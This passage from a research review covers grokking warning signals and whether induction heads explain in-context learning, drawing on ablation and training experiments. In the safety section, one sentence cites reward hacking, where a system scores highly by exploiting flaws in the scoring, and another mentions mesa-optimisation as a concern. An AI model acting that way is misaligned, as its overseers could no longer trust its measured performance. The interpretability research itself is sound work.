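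Truong and colleagues found nearly the same exponent, between 7.1 and 7.9, for four different moduli. It roughly doubled, to 15.5, in a transformer without layer normalisation, a common operation that rescales a network's internal values. With layer normalisation the effect mostly disappeared, because the size of most weights then has little influence on the output. On sparse parity, where the network must find the few relevant bits in a string, holding the norm high had no more effect than weaker weight decay would have.

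These experiments establish a cause of the delay in some networks, but they do not provide a forecast of its length, because calculating ρ requires the norm at which an undisturbed network grokked.

### Oscillations in the loss

The early oscillations that Notsawo and colleagues reported are the oldest of the proposed warning signals. They split the loss curve into waves of different frequencies and measured the strength of the slow ones. This method needs only the loss from before the jump, which every training run records. The signal doesn't predict when the jump will happen, so it has no timing constants to carry over to another task.

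The oscillations are probably not a general precursor of grokking. Ridge regression can grok even when trained by gradient descent with a small learning rate, which lowers the training loss steadily, without oscillation. A detector that relied on oscillations would miss these cases. The oscillations may well come from the optimiser and learning rate that researchers tend to use in grokking experiments.

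### Curvature of the loss

Yongzhong Xu's *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) measures how much the order of training steps affects the resulting weights, and uses this as a signal. Starting from the same weights, Xu takes a step on one batch of training data, A, and then one on another, B, and separately takes the steps in the reverse order. If the slope of the loss is nearly constant in that region, both routes end in nearly the same place. The more the slope changes from point to point, the further apart they usually end. The "commutator defect" is the distance between the two end points divided by the product of the lengths of the steps on A and on B.

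An alarm goes off when the defect exceeds ten times its early value and is above 20. Xu tested it on SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and on a task of tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, the alarm went off before grokking, by 800 to 112,000 steps. In the remaining run, it never went off. On the bracket task, it went off before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked.

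Xu also fitted a law for the lead time on SCAN:

lead time = 0.149 · T_grok^1.18

The fitted curve accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in lead time, but it cannot forecast anything, because its input is the step at which grokking happens (T_grok). The close fit is also unsurprising, because lead time is T_grok minus the step of the alarm, and the alarms all came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. For the slowest runs, lead time and T_grok are therefore almost equal. When grokking comes later than about step 39,000, the curve gives a lead time longer than the run itself.

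The step at which the alarm goes off is little help in predicting how much longer a network will take to grok. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the alarm went off at step 1,500, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. In three bracket runs that shared a learning rate, the alarm always went off at step 200, and the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

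The lead time also depends on the definition of grokking. Those three bracket runs had an average lead of about 4,700 steps when Xu required 98 per cent accuracy on three consecutive tests. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu dates grokking to the first test above 95 per cent, and the average lead for the same three seeds falls to 800 steps.

Xu reports no false positives in six runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the six grokked. The paper does not give the number of false alarms, and there is some reason to expect them. Xu mentions that curvature grew 30 to 50 times even in earlier modular arithmetic runs that did not grok, well past the tenfold growth that is one part of the threshold. Wang and colleagues' rule looked much worse once they counted its false alarms, and Xu's might too.

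Xu used the same two alarm thresholds on all three kinds of task. Adding noise that increases the curvature made networks grok about 32 per cent sooner on SCAN and 40 per cent sooner on brackets, but had no effect on modular arithmetic. Suppressing the corresponding part of the gradient delayed or prevented grokking on all three.

### Geometry of the representations

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looks for the change inside the network. The method takes the network's internal values just before the output layer for a set of held-out examples and groups them by correct answer. It then divides the average squared distance between the groups' centres by the average squared spread within the groups. This ratio rises as examples with the same answer move together and those with different answers move apart. The method raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

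Over eight seeds of multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came an average of 950 steps before test accuracy reached 95 per cent (standard deviation 250). Grokking happened between steps 4,200 and 5,900. In a single run on combining permutations of five objects, the lead was 14,800 steps. An alarm based on the weight norm came about 450 steps after grokking in the eight multiplication runs.

The lead disappears as training data become more plentiful.

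| Share of the table used for training | Step of grokking | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| 30% | 3,800 | 500 |
| 40% | 3,000 | −500 |
| 50% | 3,100 | 0 |

Golwala attributes this to the shorter gap between memorising and generalising. The choice of baseline must also contribute. With 40 per cent of the table, the network grokked at step 3,000, the same step at which the method takes its baseline. Fixing the baseline there assumes that grokking will come later, so using the rule requires knowing roughly when to expect it.

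A more basic difficulty is that the method needs held-out examples with their correct answers, and anyone who has those can measure test accuracy directly. In a trial of early stopping, Golwala measured test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm in five runs and found 7, 32, 35, 37 and 99 per cent. In four of the five, the network was already answering many unseen examples correctly by then, which makes the signal closer to what Howe calls a nowcast than its average lead suggests. An alarm based on the first clear rise in accuracy might have given nearly as much warning, but Golwala does not make that comparison.

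The test accuracies also show that the alarm is a poor indicator of how much longer grokking will take, and Golwala says it does not predict this. The experiments do not measure false alarms, because the only runs that never grokked were two in which Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth after the alarm, and those would very probably have grokked without the cut.

### Is grokking a phase transition?

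Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, by analogy with freezing or magnetisation. In physics, a steep curve alone does not establish a phase transition. A finite system always changes smoothly, however abrupt the change looks, so physicists study systems of increasing size and check whether the change sharpens towards a discontinuity. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*.

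They treated the modulus p as system size and f, the share of the table used for training, as temperature. For each trained network they calculated m, which measures how strongly the network's internal values on unseen examples are concentrated in a few directions. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the variation along the five main directions to the variation along all the others. The main survey covered 13 primes and 10 values of f, with 50 seeds for each combination.

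The central test uses a ratio from statistical physics called the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the brackets stand for averages over seeds. It describes the shape of the distribution of m and does not depend on its scale. At a genuine transition, the curves of U against f for different sizes should all cross near one point. They crossed near f = 0.39. In a follow-up with six primes up to 397 and more closely spaced values of f, they crossed near 0.42, and the spread between crossings narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019.

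The team also examined how much m varied between seeds. The peak of this variation should keep growing with p if there is a transition, and level off if the change is smooth. Continued growth fitted the data better in both surveys. In the follow-up, it fitted better by 16.8 on a standard measure, which corresponds to a likelihood about 4,400 times as high. But the comparison used only six primes and one formula for levelling off.

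Bi and colleagues list the results that would have counted against their account: curves that failed to sharpen with p, crossings that drifted, variation that levelled off, or a common crossing that vanished in the finer survey. The physical analogy therefore yielded risky predictions about larger moduli, and they held up. The type of transition remains unclear. The values of U at the largest moduli suggest an abrupt switch between two states, like freezing, but the networks near the boundary did not divide into two distinct groups, as they should in such a switch.

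The boundary could help predict whether a network will generalise, given the modulus and the amount of data. It applies only to training of limited length, because Bi and colleagues stopped every run by step 40,000, and some networks below the boundary may have needed more steps to generalise. The measurements also come from the end of training, so they can't be used to predict when a network above the boundary will generalise.

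## How induction heads work and the original case for their importance

Researchers at Anthropic published the circuit behind induction heads in December 2021 and a study of its sudden formation in March 2022. They could therefore use the known circuit to design experiments on the jump in in-context learning, and some of those experiments could clearly have failed. The second study also made the much broader claim that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in large language models, but the evidence for that was far more indirect.

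### The circuit on a short example

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers, made up only of attention heads. Ordinary transformers also have MLP layers, in which neurons process each position separately. The team left these out because they had made little progress in understanding them.

Suppose a model has read "James Bond met James" and has to predict the next token. Neel Nanda, who worked on both papers, used a similar example on the AXRP podcast. The circuit has three steps:

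1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a record of the token it finds there.
2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, "James", with these records and attends to the position whose record matches.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, "Bond", which raises the logit for "Bond" as the next token.

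| Position | Token | Record of the preceding token | Matches the current token, "James"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | James | none | no |
| 2 | Bond | James | yes |
| 3 | met | Bond | no |
| 4 | James | met | no |

The induction head matches the current token against the records, so it attends to "Bond" and not to the first "James". The match depends only on whether two tokens are the same, so the circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

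### Why the circuit needs two layers

An attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it could attend to. Both are lists of numbers. The score that determines how much attention position i gives to position j is

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. In a one-layer model, kⱼ can depend only on the token at position j and on the position itself. The key for "Bond" is then the same whether the word before it was "James" or "the", so the head cannot look for a token that followed "James" earlier in the text.

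The previous-token head changes this by adding information about token j − 1 to position j. The induction head can compute its key from that information, so its score compares the current token with token j − 1. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and cannot use one another's output, so the two heads must be in different layers.

A one-layer model can still copy, but more crudely. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the probability of tokens that had already appeared, in places where general statistics made those tokens plausible. Such a head calculates where to attend separately from what to copy, which leads to characteristic mistakes. For example, a head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in". Elhage and colleagues found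 many such errors by reading the weights.

Induction heads work differently in some models. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another version in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its first head finds the earlier "James" and copies that token's position number to the current token. The second head then attends to the token after the earlier "James". This version also needs two layers.

### Testing the circuit

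If induction heads only compare tokens for sameness, they should work on sequences unlike anything in the training data. Elhage and colleagues tested their two-layer model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others is useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. This confirmed a fairly demanding prediction about how the same network would handle new inputs.

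The team also checked the weights. The theory requires an induction head's matching step to favour identical tokens and its copying step to raise the logit of whatever token it attends to. The matrix for each step should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that tokens raise their own scores. In all the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both matrices leaned strongly positive.

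Elhage and colleagues considered whether this was circular, since they had chosen these heads for their strong connection to the previous-token head. They replied that a strong connection need not be positive. They later found a bug in the code that measured the connections. The faulty measure was especially sensitive to the kind of link that induction heads need, so the selection was closer to the property they were testing than they had realised. But the measure captured only the size of a connection, so their reply about its sign still holds. In the corrected figure, two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to several preceding tokens.

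The simple circuit is incomplete even in very small models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss survived. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99 per cent of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches, or to the first token when there was no match, preserved about 65 per cent. Also matching on the two preceding tokens raised this to about 75 per cent.

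Longer matches are useful because a single repeated word is weak evidence of what comes next. As Nanda pointed out on AXRP, "James" is often followed by a comma. But if a model recognises a repeated 30-token passage after five tokens, it can predict the other 25 very easily. He thought the strict circuit was correct and important but only part of what these heads do. Redwood's later analysis of a two-layer model, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, also did not reach a fully specific explanation.

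### The models and the measurements

Few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, is the best-known form of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. This measure covers every way the model benefits from earlier text, but doesn't show which abilities are responsible.

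The weights of large models were too difficult to analyse mechanistically, so "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also defined induction heads by behaviour, as heads that pass the test on repeated random tokens. A head that passes this test in a large model might work differently from the two-layer circuit.

Twelve of the 34 models were small, with one to six layers, and half of these had MLP layers. Another twelve had the same designs but were trained only on books. Six "full-scale" models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the last four were part of an experiment on architecture. Each model was trained once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order.

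In the small models, the phase change came at about 1 to 3 billion training tokens, somewhat earlier than the paper's general figure of 2.5 to 5 billion. The paper says no scheduled change in the training settings explains the timing, but the small models' learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which is within the 1 to 3 billion range.

### Six arguments

Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models do most of their in-context learning with circuits like the two-layer one, except that these circuits match similar tokens as well as identical ones. They gave six arguments for this and described their evidence as preliminary and indirect.

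The first argument is that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. More than 75 per cent of the final in-context learning forms during the phase change, but the team warns against assuming that induction heads produce all of it. They also tracked each model's loss on 10,000 individual tokens and summarised the results in two dimensions. The paths of all but the one-layer models turned sharply during the phase change.

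This argument is weakest for the full-scale models because they had few snapshots. The team saved one each time the number of training steps doubled, so in the four smaller full-scale models the snapshots around the phase change fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Even a gap of a billion tokens between the two changes might not have shown up. The small models had a snapshot about every 50 million tokens, so the coincidence there is much stronger evidence.

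#### Moving the phase change

For the second argument, the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could contain an induction head. They replaced each key with a mixture of that key and the previous one:

kⱼ ← s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. When s is close to 0, the key at "Bond" is almost entirely the key for "James", so the head can find the right position without a previous-token head. The team called this design "smeared keys" and trained an ordinary model alongside each modified one for comparison.

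If induction heads are the main cause of the jump, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show it, and deeper models might show it sooner. If they are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model with smeared keys did show the jump, and the two-layer version showed it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model.

The team's main alternative explanation is that the phase change happens when models learn to chain layers together. This result shows that the jump does not require chaining, because a one-layer model has no layers to chain. In ordinary deep models, chaining may still produce other useful mechanisms at the same time as induction heads. The paper shows smeared-key results only for one and two layers. The team concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, which may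 not be the whole mechanism in larger models.

#### Removing the heads

The third argument is based on ablation, which means removing a component to see what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues zeroed the output of one attention head at a time in their small models and measured the effect on in-context learning. They ran more than 50,000 of these ablations on snapshots taken throughout training.

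In the small models without MLP layers, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. The team's explanation is that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or earlier text, so damaging the model's use of general knowledge leaves more for earlier text to contribute.

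The team recorded where every head attended before removing a head, and kept those attention patterns fixed afterwards. This isolates the effect of what the removed head copies. It also means that removing a previous-token head has little effect, because the induction head still attends to the right position. The main ablation results are therefore evidence that induction heads matter, but they don't test whether induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

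Ablation is especially informative in models without MLP layers because the logits are close to a sum of the heads' contributions, plus a term that depends only on the current token. In models with MLP layers, removing a head can disturb neurons that have little to do with its normal function, or another head can take over and hide its importance. The team therefore regarded the results for these models as only suggestive of how much the heads contribute overall.

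They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models, where testing every head takes a lot of compute. The compute required grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model a thousand times as large needs about ten thousand times as much.

#### From small models to large ones

The other three arguments give reasons why the results from small models might extend to larger ones. The fourth is that some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model met the definition of an induction head and also did something more abstract. One matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lists such as "July bird: 0" and "gray strawberry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65 per cent of its attention went to earlier lines of the correct type, compared with the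 roughly 25 per cent expected if it had spread its attention evenly across the four types.

These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy. The team chose them because they were striking, so they do not show how often induction heads behave this way or how much of the model's in-context learning depends on this behavior. The translation head also copied only weakly, scoring 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, and did not always raise the logit of the correct word directly.

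The fifth argument is that the mechanism itself should produce in-context learning. An induction head looks up what happened in similar cases earlier in the text, so its predictions should improve as the text gets longer and contains more cases. This is a good reason to expect induction heads to contribute to in-context learning in any model that has them, but it is almost no evidence of how much they contribute. In two-layer models without MLP layers, the team saw no other plausible explanation. Simple copying heads also exist in one-layer models, which never show the jump, so their presence alone doesn't explain it.

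The last argument is that, in the paper's measurements, large models go through the same phase change as small ones, also form induction heads, and gain about the same amount of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues asked where a change in mechanism would occur as models grow, and why their measurements show no sign of one.

However, the in-context learning score was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better throughout the text, but it gains its advantage early, more than half of it within the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't cover. Because the score doesn't distinguish between these models, it is unlikely to reveal a new mechanism in the larger one.

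The paper's appendix also reports differences between small and large models. Induction heads formed in the last layer of the small models without MLP layers, but mostly in the first half of the 24-layer and 40-layer models, where many later layers can process their output. Models with more than 16 layers also had a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its logit. The paper's leading alternative to its hypothesis is that larger models have room for many more combinations of heads, which together might contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

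### How strong the authors thought the case was

Olsson and colleagues rated each argument as evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. The table gives the ratings in that order, with a dash where they gave none.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearing together | medium / medium | medium / medium | medium / medium |
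| Smeared keys | medium / medium | medium / medium | weak / weak |
| Ablation | strong / strong | strong / medium | – / – |
| Abstract examples | – / – | – / – | plausibility only |
| Mechanism | strong / weak | strong / – | medium / – |
| Similarity across sizes | – / – | – / – | analogy only |
| Overall | strong / strong | strong / medium | medium / medium |

Each overall rating is based on the best argument alone. For the claim that induction heads provide most in-context learning in large models, only the first argument is rated medium. The overall rating for that claim therefore depends on two changes appearing together in models with 14 or 15 snapshots each, and it seems generous.

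The first argument is also mostly post hoc. Chris Olah, a co-author, noticed the bump in the loss of a two-layer model, looked at which predictions had changed most, and from there connected the bump to in-context learning. Finding the same pattern in many other models makes a coincidence unlikely, but the hypothesis came from that pattern.

The smeared-key and ablation experiments tested the account more severely. It would have been wrong even for small models if the one-layer model had shown no jump despite being able to form induction heads, or if in-context learning had survived their removal. The team does not say in the paper that it recorded these predictions in advance, but the smeared-key result is hard to explain without induction heads.

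The claim about large models was a conjecture, and the authors said they published it partly so that others could establish it more firmly. Tom Lieberum, then a student at the University of Amsterdam, applied their behavioural test to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. His result supports the claim that induction heads are widespread, but it doesn't measure their importance. Other researchers later ran the obvious missing test, which was to remove induction heads from larger models.

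Some early coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. Quanta Magazine reported in April 2022 that the findings "carry over" to full-scale models and that induction heads appeared to contribute to abilities including arithmetic. Olsson and colleagues ran no experiments on arithmetic and mention it only as an example of an ability that can appear abruptly or that a model can pick up from a prompt.

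### Why phase changes seemed important for safety

Olsson and colleagues said they ultimately aimed to make people confident that neural networks are safe by working out how they function. They were concerned about phase changes because harmful behaviour might also appear abruptly, leaving researchers and society little time to prepare. As an example, they cited earlier work on reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They hoped that studying one phase change closely would teach them about other phase changes, and believed the one they studied was the first to be explained mechanistically.

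In-context learning raised a separate concern, because a model's behaviour can change during use even though its parameters stay fixed. Some safety researchers had suggested that a model might develop an internal process that pursues its own objectives, known as mesa-optimisation, and that it could operate through in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of this. In their smallest models, in-context learning worked mainly by a fairly simple process of looking up and copying earlier text.

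The paper explains why in-context learning improves when induction heads form, but gives no method for predicting when they will form or what the next abrupt change will be. Nanda said on AXRP that he thought forecasts were more likely to influence what AI developers do, while understanding was more useful for judging what is happening inside a model. He also thought it plausible that researchers who became really good at mechanistic interpretability would be good at forecasting.

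## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning in larger models

Olsson and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that induction heads account for most in-context learning in language models of any size. If so, a large model should lose most of its in-context learning when researchers remove its induction heads, and a model prevented from forming those heads should never gain much of it. Other researchers have since run both experiments. The conjecture has held up fairly well on the measure Olsson and colleagues used, but badly on few-shot accuracy, which is what most people mean by in-context learning.

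### Two measures under one name

Olsson and colleagues used the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens to measure in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) recommend calling this gap the token-loss difference, to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy, which is the share of new questions a model answers correctly after reading worked examples in the prompt.

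A model can do well on one measure of in-context learning and poorly on the other. Copying alone makes late tokens easier to predict than early ones, because names and phrases recur in most texts. But copying cannot complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because "Cairo" appears nowhere in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate what it calls an abstractive task. In an extractive task, the model has to pick the answer out of the prompt.

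### Function vector heads

Two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, proposed a mechanism better suited to abstractive tasks. A function vector is a list of numbers, built from the outputs of certain attention heads, that represents the task the examples demonstrate. Adding the function vector for antonyms to a model's internal values can make it produce antonyms even if the prompt contains no examples of them. Function vector heads pass on something closer to an instruction, rather than a particular token from the prompt as induction heads do.

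Todd's group tests for function vector heads in three steps, which Yin and Steinhardt also follow:

1. Average a head's output over many ordinary prompts for one task, such as naming capitals.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

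The average rise over many tasks is the head's function vector score. Yin and Steinhardt treated the top 2 per cent of heads on this score as function vector heads, and the top 2 per cent on the prefix-matching score as induction heads.

### Removing each kind of head

A comparison of induction heads and function vector heads covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. In seven of the models, no head belonged to both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores used to identify the two kinds of head were correlated. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher prefix-matching score, the measure used for induction heads, than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly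 high on the function vector score.

Other teams had removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, in one case from a 66-billion-parameter model, and seen few-shot accuracy fall. Given the correlation, those heads may have mattered for a reason other than prefix matching. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and spared the top induction heads when they removed function vector heads. They removed between 1 and 20 per cent of all heads, replacing each head's output with its average, and tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to select the heads.

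| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing function vector heads | About the same as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger than for function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, but the gap narrows with size |
| Function vector heads, sparing induction heads | Large drop, and the gap between the two kinds widens with size | Smaller |

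In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. Induction heads therefore become less important as models grow. This trend is the opposite of the one that would support the conjecture, which extends a result from small models to large ones.

The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected those heads for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts and then measured few-shot accuracy, whereas they selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing does not remove this advantage. Ablating induction heads without strong function vector behaviour lowered accuracy no more than ablating random heads, which is stronger evidence. However, because this test spared heads that score highly on both measures, it does not show which behaviour makes those heads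 useful.

### Ablations from 2026

The same split appears in larger models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three models in the 3-billion-parameter class. One was an ordinary transformer, one grew from four layers to 36 during training by duplicating blocks of layers, and one ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. On both measures, the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one, so the importance of these heads depends on a model's design as well as its size.

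Kapl and colleagues also measured how the damage changed through the text after removing 9 per cent of heads. The damage from removing function vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. In the ordinary model, however, removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads even late in the text. Equal damage to early and late tokens does not change the token-loss difference. The token-loss difference therefore identifies the heads that help a model benefit from additional context, which may not be the heads that matter most for predicting late tokens.

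Induction heads are still important for copying in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models 500 words in random order, repeated one of them, and measured the probability the models assigned to the word that had followed it. In one version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, this probability fell from 0.42 per cent with one induction head removed to 0.02 per cent with 100 removed. Removing random heads usually raised the probability. In a few-shot task that required reproducing lists of 14 letters in order, removing induction heads from Llama and Qwen models hurt performance more than removing random ones. Induction heads can therefore also matter for few-shot accuracy when the task is to copy.

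Saldaña Ulloa (2026) found in *Reading Without a Reader* that removing only the strongest induction head made copying significantly worse in three models with up to 410 million parameters, but had a weak or unclear effect in the GPT-2 family.

Function vector heads also vary more than group averages suggest. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied candidate heads in three Pythia models on two tasks with hidden rules and two possible answers. Some heads, which Wang calls writers, supported the correct answer, while others, called cancellers, worked against it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task.

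In one combination, removing the writers reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. An experiment that removed only the whole group would have missed both effects. Opposing effects could also have cancelled out among the induction heads that seemed unimportant in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, since Olsson and colleagues had already seen a few heads that attend to the right token but lower its logit. However, accuracy in the combination Wang tested was only 54.6 per cent before anything was removed, barely better than guessing.

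### Training a model without rewarding copying

Removing heads from a finished model cannot show whether the model needed them while it was learning. Şahin and colleagues instead trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with a method they call HAPAX. HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it have already appeared as a pair in the same context. When "James Bond" occurs for a second time, the model still reads "Bond" but is not trained to predict it. This removed 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the loss.

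The method worked, though not completely. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7 per cent accuracy and the HAPAX model with 13.3 per cent. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5 per cent, so the drop depended on which tokens were left out. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was about a third of the ordinary model's. Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80 per cent, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

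Few-shot accuracy depended heavily on the type of task.

| Few-shot tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Word forms and meanings (4 abstractive tasks) | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| Translating single words (8 abstractive tasks) | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering questions about passages (3 abstractive tasks) | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Choosing the first of three words (extractive) | 94.9% | 19.1% |
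| Finding a person's name (extractive) | 72.0% | 19.9% |

On average, abstractive in-context learning held up when copying was greatly reduced, but extractive learning got much worse. Two models with 2.8 billion parameters each showed the same pattern, with abstractive accuracy of 23.0 per cent for the ordinary model and 25.2 per cent for HAPAX.

Şahin and colleagues also tested the 1-billion-parameter models with prompts in which no example had the same answer as the question. HAPAX scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. They conclude that some of the ordinary model's usual accuracy comes from copying answers from the examples. This is probably right, but the test also favours a model that has learned to avoid repetition. Under normal conditions, the larger HAPAX model labelled the sentiment of sentences correctly only 28.8 per cent of the time, worse than guessing at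 random between "positive" and "negative". When the correct label was missing from the examples, it was right 86.7 per cent of the time. The model apparently tends to give whichever label the prompt does not contain.

Tasks whose answers rarely repeat give cleaner evidence. The smaller HAPAX model scored 78.2 per cent on past tenses, compared with 55.3 for the ordinary model, and 76.6 per cent on plurals, compared with 63.9.

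The same experiment supports the original account when in-context learning is measured as that account measured it, by the token-loss difference. This measure jumped early in the ordinary model's training, but in the HAPAX model it never jumped and instead got worse. When the team calculated it only from tokens that copying could not have predicted, the jump disappeared from the ordinary model as well. This is stronger evidence than two changes appearing together, because the team intervened on the cause. It also narrows the original result, since the jump seems to mark the arrival of copying rather than of in-context learning in general.

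### Failed attempts to suppress the heads directly

Before settling on HAPAX, the team tried four ways of suppressing induction heads themselves, and none worked.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Penalise prefix matching on random repeated sequences | Prefix matching and copying continued in natural text |
| Penalise prefix matching on the training text | Scores fell, but the model still copied by attending one position away from the usual one |
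| Reset the weights of any head with a score above 0.3 | A 160-million-parameter model formed about three times as many induction heads as usual |
| Reset those weights and the optimiser's stored information about them | Training stalled and prefix-matching scores rose in every head |

The second failure shows that a model can copy well with low prefix-matching scores, so studies that rely on these scores, the usual test for induction heads, can miss a circuit that does the same job. Together, the four results suggest that models will develop some way to copy as long as the training text rewards it, even if researchers block a particular head or attention pattern.

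### Induction heads as a step towards function vectors

Yin and Steinhardt partly defend the 2022 account. In the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, or after roughly 2 billion tokens, and function vector heads appeared at about step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had high prefix-matching scores earlier in training, and those scores fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared.

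Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more complex one. If so, Olsson and colleagues were right about how in-context learning begins, but not about what sustains it in larger models. The conjecture does not explain why some function vector heads never had high prefix-matching scores. Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, so that their prefix-matching scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. But removing function vector heads with low prefix-matching scores still seriously damages in-context learning, which is hard to explain if induction is essential to what these heads do.

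The HAPAX results count against the strongest version of the defence, in which the abrupt formation of induction heads has to come first. Function vector heads formed in the HAPAX model anyway, and removing them still hurt abstractive accuracy. When the examples did not contain the correct answer, both kinds of model began to improve at about the same time. In two further pairs of runs, accuracy on that test stayed below 3 per cent until step 3,000. The earlier rise that Yin and Steinhardt saw may therefore have come partly from models copying answers from the examples.

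A weaker version of the claim is still possible, because HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it. A stricter variant also excluded near-repetitions from the loss, such as the same word with and without a space before it. Copying accuracy fell by 89 per cent, and abstractive accuracy fell to 10.9 per cent, about half the ordinary model's. But this variant excluded 52.5 per cent of tokens, and the team ran its random control only for the milder one. The drop in abstractive accuracy could come from losing copying as a useful precursor or from learning on fewer tokens.

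### Where the conjecture stands

| Measure | How the conjecture has fared |
|---|---|
| Token-loss difference | Largely supported: the early jump depends on copying, and induction heads matter more than function vector heads in most models tested |
| Few-shot accuracy, answer in the prompt | Supported in part: suppressing copying does severe damage, and removing induction heads impairs ordered recall |
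| Few-shot accuracy, answer not in the prompt | Contradicted above about 1 billion parameters |

Even when in-context learning is measured by the token-loss difference, the evidence does not establish that induction heads produce most of it. Yin and Steinhardt show only that induction heads matter more than function vector heads, and this advantage shrinks as models grow. The largest model in the controlled ablations also has only 7 billion parameters, compared with 13 billion for the largest in the 2022 study.

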